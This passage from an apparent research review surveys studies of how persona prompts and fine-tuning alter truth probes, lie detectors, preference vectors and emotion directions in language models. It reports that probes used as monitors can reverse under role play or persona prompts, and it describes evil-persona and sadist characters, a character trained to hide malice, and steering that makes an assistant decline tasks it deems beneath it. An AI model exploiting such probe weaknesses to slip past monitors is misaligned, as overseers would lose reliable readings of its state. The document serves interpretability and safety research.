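The liberal–conservative axis changed by far the most, as expected when the prompt assigns the model a political side. The next largest changes are more informative because they involve concepts the prompt doesn't mention. Under the liberal persona, "collective" is associated with "successful" (0.38) and "strong" (0.35), while under the conservative persona it is nearly unrelated to either. The conservative persona links "hard" with "good" (0.29) and "strong" (0.55, compared with 0.26 for the liberal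 persona). It also weakly links "masculine" with "strong", while the liberal persona weakly links "feminine" with "us". Kozlowski and colleagues note that political scientists have described similar differences between American liberals and conservatives, including an emphasis on equality versus individualism and on care versus strictness.

Part of the change may reflect the answer the model is about to produce rather than the words themselves. At the last token of a request for its associations with "lawyer", the model is already computing its answer, and a conservative's answer would differ from a liberal's. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences between the personas had nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.95) but were about half as large. The researchers also used only one sentence for each persona, so we don't know how much the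 results depend on its wording.

### Agreement between models and with partisan text

Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the 528 alignments under each persona in eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the conservative values from the liberal ones, and then they correlated these differences between models. The average correlation over the 28 pairs was 0.84 at three quarters of the models' depth. Because the subtraction removes whatever the two personas have in common, this agreement reflects the effect of the persona and not the general similarity of the models.

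To test whether the models' changes resemble real political differences, Kozlowski and colleagues trained two versions of word2vec, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. They trained one on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones, with about 69 million tokens each. The differences between the two versions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas. The researchers provisionally conclude that a persona prompt produces a representation space like the one a model would get from training on that side's texts.

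The liberal–conservative axis is in 32 of the 528 pairs, and those pairs change so much that they could account for a large part of the agreement in both correlations. A correlation without them would show how far the subtler changes recur. For the word2vec comparison, the researchers also chose the training settings after trying several configurations, without preregistering a plan. But even if both correlations are somewhat too high, the finding has been replicated more broadly than most findings about personas, in eight models from four families. It covers only two personas, though, and they are opposites within one country's politics.

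### Steering one concept and measuring another

If the new alignments affect how the model uses its concepts, pushing it along one axis should change its judgements on another, and the size of this spillover should depend on the persona. To test this, the researchers asked Llama whether it associated a word more with "good" or with "bad", for instance, and steered it along a different axis, such as soft–hard, at the last token before its answer:

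x′ = x ± 0.33 × (length of x) × u

where u is the axis scaled to length 1. They measured the change in log P("good") − log P("bad"), averaged over 1,000 words, and repeated this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes. The table shows how well the alignments under each prompt predicted the spillovers.

| Alignments used for the prediction | Liberal persona's spillovers | Conservative persona's spillovers |
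|---|---|---|
| The persona's own | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant's | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona's | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own alignments gave the best predictions. The opposite persona's alignments also worked fairly well, because most relations between concepts, such as kind and good, are the same for both. A more specific test looked only at the differences between the personas. Where two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, spillover also tended to be larger under the liberal persona (correlation 0.69).

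This connects the geometry to the model's output, which correlations between activations could not do. It also means a steering vector can have different side effects under different personas. However, the researchers tested only one-word ratings and intervened at the token that produces the answer, so the effect on longer text is unknown.

### Fixed probes on contested statements

Kozlowski and colleagues next trained probes without a persona and applied them unchanged to the two political personas. They trained the truth probes on uncontroversial claims based on Wikipedia articles, each paired with a slightly altered false version. In one pair, the true claim describes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film and the false one describes it as a romantic comedy. They trained the morality probes on 4,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as honestly telling a supervisor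 that one is ill and lying about being ill.

The researchers compared three kinds of probe, which all read the last token before the model replies:

- a linear probe on the full activation
- a probe that uses only eight SAE features
- a probe that combines the vectors for hand-picked words, such as "accurate" and "mistaken" for truth

They included the third kind because a probe that can use the whole activation may pick up accidental differences between the true and false statements in its training data.

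Without a persona, the truth probes were 94% to 99% accurate and the morality probes about 99% accurate on uncontroversial statements held out from training. Accuracy stayed high under both political personas, except that the SAE-feature truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

The contested statements gave very different results. There were 360 claims on 12 topics, including climate change, COVID-19 and election integrity, and 300 actions on 30 topics, including abortion and gun ownership. For claims that liberals would be expected to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the medians of all three probes were well below 50%. For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the probes' median probabilities of "acceptable" ranged from 3% to 21%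 under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

The probes had not changed, so the same statement must have produced a different activation. In all eight models, the readings under the two personas began to diverge at 40% to 50% of the model's depth. In one case, conservative claims moved significantly in the unexpected direction on the linear truth probe in Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model.

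The probe readings also resemble the model's behaviour. Without a system prompt, Llama tends to endorse the liberal statements and challenge the conservative ones, and the probes tend to score the liberal ones as true and the conservative ones as untrue. Under the conservative persona, Llama still rarely denies climate change, and the probes still score many conservative factual claims as untrue. The persona may change what the model represents as true, or the probes may partly detect whether the model is about to agree. An honest assistant agrees with uncontroversial statements when they are true, so training the probes on such statements can't separate truth from agreement.

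GPT-5-mini labelled each statement with the side it expected to endorse it, so the labels are hypotheses rather than survey results. Wrong labels would probably shrink the measured difference between the personas, not produce a false one. A bigger limitation is that the claims used for truth cover only 12 topics, and results for claims about the same topic are likely to be correlated.

### Other contexts that move the truth direction

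A persona is one of several kinds of context that can affect truth probes. Schouten and colleagues tested the effect of a preceding sentence, or premise. For example, the claim that some children are wet becomes more likely after a premise saying that they are playing in water. One probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on science questions without premises, gave claims an average score of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. These shifts are in the right direction, but for probes trained this way, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often moved the score about as much as the real premise did.

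The direction also seems to affect the model's reasoning. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for supporting premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the scores of the claims that followed from them fell by up to about ten percentage points. The instruction-trained version of another model, OLMo 7B, was more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true.

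An instruction can change a model's truth direction without adding any information about the world. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?", again in Llama 3.1 8B. For simple facts about cities, the truth directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles. At some layers, probes trained on plain statements also failed to transfer to statements that followed the question, so the change affected classification as well as the angle between the directions. Directions from differently worded requests to judge a statement were very similar, which suggests that the exact wording mattered much less than whether the prompt asked for a judgement at all.

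Asking the model for a judgement also helped some probes generalise. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities without this instruction, but its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 with it. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one. No such instruction made the direction work for every task, since probes trained on simple facts still did badly when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country.

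A conversation can reverse a truth probe. Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user says that today is opposite day and the model gives two wrong answers. After that, Gemma 3 27B's "factuality" direction ranked false answers to science questions above true ones. A direction for ethics also reversed, and both results recurred in Qwen3 14B. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. This forced the probe to find a direction that separates true from false answers whether or not the model is meant to lie.

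Even this sturdier direction reversed on relevant questions during longer role play. In one script, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma answered 77.8% of questions about these claims correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, although it still got 95% of general science questions right. The effect occurred even with a script written by another model. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the probe's readings partly recovered, but still did not rank the true answers above the false ones.

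The reversal can affect steering too. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer, and steering along it normally made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to say no to questions about chakras. After a conversation about consciousness, the same kind of steering worked roughly as expected. Steering that works in one long conversation therefore may not have the same effect in another.

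### Why two studies of truth seem to disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues found that historical role play barely moved false statements towards "true", while Kozlowski and colleagues found that political personas moved contested claims across the boundary between "true" and "false". The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Historical personas | Political personas |
|---|---|---|
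| Statements | settled today | disputed between the two sides |
| Persona prompt | detailed description of a character | one sentence naming a side |
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Activation used | last token of the statement | last token before the reply |
| Probe's training text | plain statements | statements with an empty system prompt |
| Main measure | average shift, compared with the distance between truths and falsehoods | probability of "true" |

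The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, since both studies include Qwen 3 8B, and the political study also covers Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the main model in the historical one. A stronger persona prompt can't explain it either, since the historical prompts were much more detailed. The kind of persona might matter, because many modern writers sincerely assert partisan claims, while most who write about the aether explain that it doesn't exist.

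The choice of statements probably explains part of the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues told the language model that wrote their statements to leave out anything subjective or still debatable. Kozlowski and colleagues chose theirs because people dispute them, and their moral questions have no agreed answer. Their results fit this explanation, because uncontroversial facts stayed in place and some of the best-established contested ones, such as the reality of climate change, seemed to resist the conservative persona. But the old falsehoods had room to move further towards true. After persona fine-tuning, they averaged 0.43 on the scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), only 0.05 higher than before.

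The results look further apart than they are because of how they are measured. A probe turns its raw score into a probability with the curve σ, which is steepest in the middle. A statement that goes from 86% to 30% has moved by about 2.7 raw units. On the historical study's probe, clear truths and falsehoods seem to be about 14 raw units apart, so the same movement would cover only a fifth of that distance. The historical study's gap of 0.86 raw units under a system prompt would raise a statement from 50% to 70%, although it looks tiny on the scale from 0 to 1. The two probes have different scales, so these comparisons are only illustrative, but they show that a small shift in the representation can change the verdict of a monitor with a fixed threshold.

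The token at which the activation is measured may matter even more. At the end of a user's statement about the aether, the model has processed the claim but has not yet taken a position on it. At the last token before a reply, the model is preparing to respond in character, and Kozlowski and colleagues report that the persona's effects are largest there. Lampinen and colleagues also found large shifts in the model's own turn, at the "yes" or "no" of its answer. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant change when the statement appeared in the model's turn, so the speaker alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. However, they did not test the point at which the model is about to judge a claim.

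### What a probe learns besides truth

The remaining difference is the probe's training data, and a separate experiment shows how much that can matter. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a wizard and a believer in phrenology. They also collected the default assistant's correct answer to each question, giving 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the default assistant would say, whatever the character believed.

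Most of the earlier probes the researchers tested seemed to work when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. But a probe can succeed in that comparison just by recognising the prompt, because every false answer comes after a persona and every true one after "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt. They also built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one follows it. For example, the model is told to answer in square brackets, and the two answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows the AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

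| Probe's training data | Separate system prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts in the model's turn | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts plus questions with forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

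All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on the last test, which suggests that they partly track whether the model is following instructions. The exception had its scores reversed on other tests. Some probes also tracked how likely an answer was, or whether it matched what a character privately believed. von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the bottom row to avoid these problems. Its training data includes questions on which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so that the obedient answer is false. This partly explains its perfect score on the instruction test, but it also did best on the personas, which were not in its training data.

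These results suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. A persona prompt is an instruction, and a reply that agrees with the persona follows it. Probes that read the model as it prepares to reply, like those of Kozlowski and colleagues, could therefore detect agreement with the persona as well as truth. The historical study would have been less exposed to this problem because it placed statements in the user's turn, where they neither follow nor break the model's instructions. As von Klinski and colleagues point out, that design does not show whether the model would have made the statements itself.

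The low score of the plain-text probe in the top row is weak evidence against the historical study, which used a similar probe. Most of the probes in this experiment came from layers around the middle of the network, and Sturgeon and colleagues' probe also fails on chat-format text at those layers, though it works at layer 56. The simple-facts probe in the second row, which learned from chat-format text, scored almost as well when both answers followed the persona prompt. This probe and the one in the bottom row show that Llama 3.3 70B still separates true from false answers while it plays a character who denies the facts, even when the persona changes the reading of another truth probe.

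The new probe may have weaknesses too. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, yet had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so there must be other cues that the researchers have not identified. They also used only questions with a settled answer. It would be harder to say what the probe should detect on contested political claims, because the default assistant's belief is not a neutral standard when the model leans liberal even without a persona.

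## A preference direction shared by the Assistant and an evil persona

Researchers can check a truth probe against the same facts whichever persona is speaking, but they have no such shared standard for preferences, because an evil persona is supposed to favour different tasks from the Assistant. Each persona might have its own representation of what it favours, or personas might share one, so that the same direction gives high scores to poems when the Assistant is active and to threats when an evil persona is. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shared direction in two chat models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

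The researchers were looking for an evaluative representation, one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Calling an ice cream "good" evaluates it, while calling it "cold" only describes it. They use "preference" to mean a stable pattern of choices and don't claim that the model enjoys anything.

### From choices to a preference vector

The method has three steps.

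1. The model sees two tasks, chooses one and completes it. The 6,000 tasks include real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests.
2. The researchers fit a number μ, called a utility, to each task so that the utilities best explain the choices. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

   P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

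Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If task A's utility is higher by 1, the model chooses A 84% of the time. The researchers then give the model each task on its own and record the residual stream x at the turn boundary, where the user's message ends and the reply begins. They fit a linear probe that predicts the task's utility as w · x + b.

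The weights w are the preference vector. The probe is never given two options together, so it must predict a task's utility from the activations for that task alone.

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They were nearly as good on topics excluded from training, at 0.83 and 0.87. But a probe could achieve much of this by recognising maths problems and harmful requests, which the model consistently likes or avoids. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the task the same and changed the preference. When they added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", or its opposite, the change in the probe's scores for cheese tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In a subtler test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to disliking it. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma,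 the task on that subject had the largest change in probe score of the 50 tasks.

### Predicting what an evil persona prefers

For the main experiment, the researchers gave Gemma six personas whose preferences differ widely: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in suffering. They measured each persona's utilities separately. Only the utilities of Kross, the "evil" persona, correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146).

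The researchers then applied the probe trained on the Assistant to activations recorded while Gemma was playing Kross. Its predictions correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243. This is a weak correlation, accounting for only about 6% of the variance, but the comparison with −0.146 is more informative. Suppose the Assistant gives a poem a utility of 2, a recipe 1 and a threatening letter −3, and an evil persona reverses all three signs. A probe that always predicts the Assistant's utilities would have a correlation of −1 with the evil persona's utilities, while one that predicts the active persona's utilities would have a correlation of +1. The real probe was far from perfect, but its predictions shifted from the Assistant's preferences towards Kross's without retraining.

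A probe that ignores the persona could still beat the baseline of −0.146 by accident. This could happen if the probe had learned the Assistant's liking for fiction but not its dislike of harm, and Kross happened to like fiction too. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. All 42 combinations beat the correlation between the two personas' utilities, which is harder to explain as an accident of this kind.

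The probes' predictions are still biased towards the persona they were trained on. When neither persona was the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of its training persona and only 0.43 with those of the persona it was supposed to predict. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation with a new persona's utilities from 0.49 to 0.71. This suggests that some of the failures come from fitting a probe to patterns specific to one persona. The abstract of an earlier version of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas", but the revised version says only that some preference information transfers.

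The result for Kross also depends on the details of the method. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an Assistant-trained probe had a correlation of −0.16 with Kross's utilities in the same model. That experiment used a neighbouring token and layer and a different set of tasks, so it's unclear what caused the change. A probe trained on another villain, Mortivex, reached 0.68. Similarly, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that trait vectors extracted under different personas differ from the Assistant's, and that these differences are associated with differences in how well steering and probes work. Its traits include assertiveness, so the problem is not limited to preferences.

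### Harmful tasks that score higher than harmless ones

A more direct test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The researchers supplied an answer that fulfilled each request and read Gemma's activations at the end of the answer. As a control, they used the same utilities to train a probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This shows how much one could predict from the text of the conversation, including the persona's description. The table gives the average score for harmful conversations minus the average for harmless ones.

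| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector ranked harmless tasks higher under the Assistant and harmful tasks higher under Kross. The encoder's ranking did not reverse, but the difference between harmless and harmful tasks shrank by about two thirds, so the text explains part of the shift. The Aura persona also reduced the difference in Gemma without reversing it, which suggests that a persona prompt alone is not enough to cause the reversal.

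The clean reversal occurred only in Gemma, at the end of the supplied answer. The difference moved towards zero but stayed negative at the end of the answer in Qwen and at the end of the user's message in both models. For political statements, Qwen's scores reversed between a Democratic and a Republican persona, but Gemma's did not. The encoder is also an imperfect control, because its ranking of true and false statements reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie. A better text encoder might therefore also reverse on the harmful tasks.

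### Steering six personas with one vector

Trait steering usually adds a vector at every token. Gilg and colleagues instead added the preference vector to the tokens that describe one task and subtracted it from those that describe the other:

x′ = x ± c × R × u

Here u is the vector scaled to length 1, R is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and c is at most 0.06. They steered Gemma at layer 23 of 62 and showed every pair of tasks in both orders.

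As c went from −0.06 to +0.06, the Assistant's probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. With the same vector, the average over the six other personas rose from about 0.05 to 0.95, with increases for individual personas ranging from 0.81 to 0.96. Random directions had no effect on the Assistant's choices. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. The researchers chose the largest value of c after seeing the results, but an effect of this size is unlikely to depend on that choice.

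The layer seems to matter more. Steering in the earlier report used a probe from layer 31, where preferences were easiest to read, and shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points. The later experiments found the strongest effects between layers 17 and 26. In another test, the researchers copied the activations at the end of one prompt into a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. Copying at layers 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices, but copying at layer 24 or earlier reversed almost none. Gemma may evaluate the tasks in the middle layers and then store its choice at the end of the prompt, where later layers use it. If so, steering the task descriptions at layer 31 comes too late to have much effect.

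The vector's effect on longer answers depended on the persona. When the researchers asked Kross to reflect on himself, steering raised the evilness of his answers from 3.14 to 4.9 on a judge's scale. The Assistant's answers stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The direction may therefore strengthen whatever the active persona favours, and it doesn't seem to represent evil as such.

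### Weaker results in a larger model

Steering had little effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. It changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better than Gemma's. The researchers tried six layers, and at the best one they raised c as high as 2 without finding a clear trend. The pilot used ten pairs of tasks, so it could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as Gemma's. Qwen's architecture may explain the difference. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, and earlier work found that steering along a single direction has weaker effects in such models. But the two models also differ in size, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and architecture.

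Transfer also nearly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe worked on its own persona, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. Gilg and colleagues contrast these results with the typical range of 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted personas. But that range comes from Gemma, so the comparison changes both the model and the way the persona was created. The difference is also smaller than that range suggests, because the Assistant's probe reached only 0.243 for Gemma's evil persona. As with Kross, interpreting the −0.10 requires a baseline, which is the correlation between the sadist's utilities and the Assistant's. If that were −0.5, the probe's predictions would still have shifted some way towards the sadist's preferences.

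Fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary chat model beat the baseline for all 11 fine-tuned characters tested. The largest gain was for a character trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's, but a correlation of 0.25 with the probe's predictions. Each character's result comes from the best of several layers, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would with a layer fixed in advance.

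Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress the preferences of different personas into a shared space, while larger models have room to keep them separate. The results are weak evidence for this. The two models that showed transfer have 27 and 8 billion parameters, and the one that didn't has 122 billion, but it also differs from them in architecture and training data. A better test would compare several sizes from one model family, using the same personas and kind of fine-tuning.

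### One direction among several

The researchers also tested whether the preference vector is unique. They removed it from Gemma's recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction, and repeated the process. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. The later probes predicted utilities almost as well as the first on tasks from familiar topics, but their performance collapsed on new topics, so these probes had probably learned facts about particular topics.

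Across a varied set of personas, however, the second direction correlated with the personas' utilities nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third worked for some personas but did badly on those that reverse the Assistant's preferences. At least two directions therefore carry information about how preferences change between personas, and a researcher who found the second direction before the first might have called it the preference vector.

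Gemma doesn't need the original vector to make its choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token during a run, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where adding the vector had its largest effect. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%. The researchers think the computation is spread over many directions, so removing this one has little effect. To test this, they would need to remove a whole set of preference directions at once.

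The probes trained on different personas are also dissimilar as vectors. Their average cosine similarity was 0.09, and the highest was 0.31, between the mathematician and the strategist. This is consistent with the transfer results, because Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine showed that probes at right angles can still sort examples in the same way. "Shared direction" therefore means that one probe works on several personas, even though training a separate probe on each persona gives different vectors.

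### Preference or compliance

Kross's prompt states what he likes, so the probe might simply detect tasks that fit that prompt. The previous section gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since many of the fixed truth probes partly tracked whether an answer obeyed the system prompt.

Gilg and colleagues give six replies.

- Steering can make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. If the vector simply increased obedience to Kross's prompt, it should favour the harmful task wherever the researchers added it.
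- When they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, steering still moved choices from about 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 before.
- The fine-tuned Llama characters had no persona prompt to comply with.
- A prompt saying that the model loves maths but hates cheese doesn't settle whether it should like a maths problem about cheese. The probe still followed the model's choices in such cases.
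- The researchers trained the original probe without any persona prompt. They acknowledge that this is an argument about what is likely and not an experimental result.
- Steering changes the Assistant's behaviour in open conversation even though it has no persona prompt. At strong positive settings it turns down work that it considers beneath it, which is hardly compliance.

The fine-tuned characters and the conflicting instructions are the strongest evidence, because simple obedience gives no clear prediction in either case. The first reply is less decisive than it seems, because the vector could mean "this is the task the instructions call for". Adding it to a harmless task would then mark that task as the one to choose, and the evil persona would choose it to comply. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a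 task stands out in the prompt.

A reader of the earlier report suggested that the probe instead detects what is likely to appear in the answer. The author replied that the probe reads each task alone, when the model has no choice to make. This rules out a signal for which task will win a particular comparison, but the model is still prompted to carry out each task, so the probe could partly detect how readily it is about to do so.

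The direction may also represent approval more generally. It separated true statements from false ones in both models, although the researchers had trained it only on task choices. In Gemma, the order of the two groups reversed for a persona who lies compulsively. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found an axis in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that tracks the model's judgments of both what is good and what is true. They derived it from the model's support for or opposition to 175 statements about values. Scores on it correlated at 0.96 with scores on an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with scores on an axis for true and false statements about alphabetical order. They did not test personas, but a persona that changes what the model endorses could move activations along such an axis without having a separate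 set of preferences.

Some directions that look evaluative do not control choices between options. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is going well. Steering along it makes the model more or less likely to reconsider its work on a maths problem. But raising an option's value in the user's message did not make the model choose that option more often. The model may therefore represent confidence in a course of action differently from preference for a task, even though both distinguish good from bad.

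### Emotion directions across characters

Emotions raise a similar question, because a story character, a user and the Assistant can all be afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) calculated vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the model's average activations as it read short stories about characters with each emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker, and that the directions for the present speaker overlap with those from third-person stories. Claude therefore seems to reuse part of its representation of a fictional character's fear when the present speaker in a conversation is afraid. Steering with the emotion vectors also changed Claude's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

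Similar directions exist in a model without an Assistant. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories. The main difference between its emotion vectors was again valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and it correlated at 0.72 with human ratings (0.81 in Claude). Some of this correlation comes from the words themselves, because it was already 0.48 before the first layer. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small chat models, but the valence direction was unstable from layer to layer. Both replications support a common way of representing emotions in stories, but neither used steering, so they don't show that it affects behaviour.

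Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether it matters who has the emotion. Models read fixed descriptions of visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They steered the model along a valence direction while it processed the visits to one place, then switched the steering off and asked it to choose. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that place. In the three models tested, the effect was about as large when the visitor was a woman called Maya as when it was the model itself, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. Steering also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never visited either place. The value apparently becomes attached to the place and can then affect anyone's choice.

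Who made the visit still mattered somewhat. When Maya and the model both visited the places in one conversation, steering the model's own visits had somewhat more effect on its choice, and steering Maya's visits had more effect on its prediction of her choice. The basic effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or in Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues' preference vector worked well.

The representation of pain seems to depend much more on who is affected. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a direction for pain in 25 open models that responded more strongly to first-person sentences about pain than to third-person ones, though it responded to both. In conversations, it responded when a user mistreated the model but not when the user described their own suffering, while directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. The researchers built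 all of these directions from sentences followed by "I feel:", so that ending alone can't explain why only the pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model.

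## Single features tested on reworded prompts and at different strengths

Researchers who build a pain direction from sentences about pain know what went into it. An SAE feature comes without a name, so they have to infer one from the texts that activate it. They then often use the name to explain what the feature does. For instance, a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" is assumed to make the model deny having feelings. Several studies from 2026 tested such explanations by rewording texts, varying the steering strength or comparing features with random directions.

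### From active texts to a label

After a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, researchers usually score the description, as Ronge and colleagues explain. The language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Both the description and the score concern the input to the model being studied. A description can get a perfect score even if the feature has no effect on that model's output, so it is only a hypothesis about what the feature causes.

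A label can also misdescribe the inputs that activate a feature. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an older language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme, but the theme changed when the researchers used a different dataset. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a theme that seems to be the neuron's meaning can partly reflect the dataset. The researchers recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

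Ronge and colleagues found similar problems with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they steered against it while the model continued a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The effect of steering therefore matched what activated the feature rather than its label. A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on mentions of photographic exposure. Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

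These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common bad labels are. Another coffee feature was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it had the expected effect. But the descriptions didn't show which features would work as described.

### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check a feature's label at only one steering strength. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. The texts that most activated it often began with the model denying that it has personal thoughts or emotions, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 12 answers to each question at each of five strengths.

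The strength is the length of the vector added at every token. For comparison, the model's activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577 on a set of test prompts. If the feature simply causes disclaimers, subtracting it should make them rarer, and adding it should not.

| | −1000 | −500 | Unsteered | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
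| Answers flagged as broken by a standard check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to unsteered text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers, out of 96 | 28 | 86 | 89 | 12 | 0 |

Disclaimers almost disappeared at both extremes, so a researcher who tried only −1000 would conclude that the feature causes disclaimers, and one who tried only +1000 would conclude that it prevents them.

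The bottom row suggests that much of the change came from damage to the text. The standard check flags an answer if it is very short, repeats a word six times in a row or contains a long run of one character. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a stricter test, which counts an answer as intact only if it never repeats a sequence of five words and more than 60% of its words are different. At +1000, no answer was intact, so the absence of disclaimers is weak evidence of what the feature normally does. Text that repeats the same few phrases will rarely contain a disclaimer, whatever direction caused the damage.

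At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher. Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words, and in one answer the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret this as a second behaviour produced by the same direction. But only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others started repeating phrases about pondering the nature of things, which the standard check never flagged.

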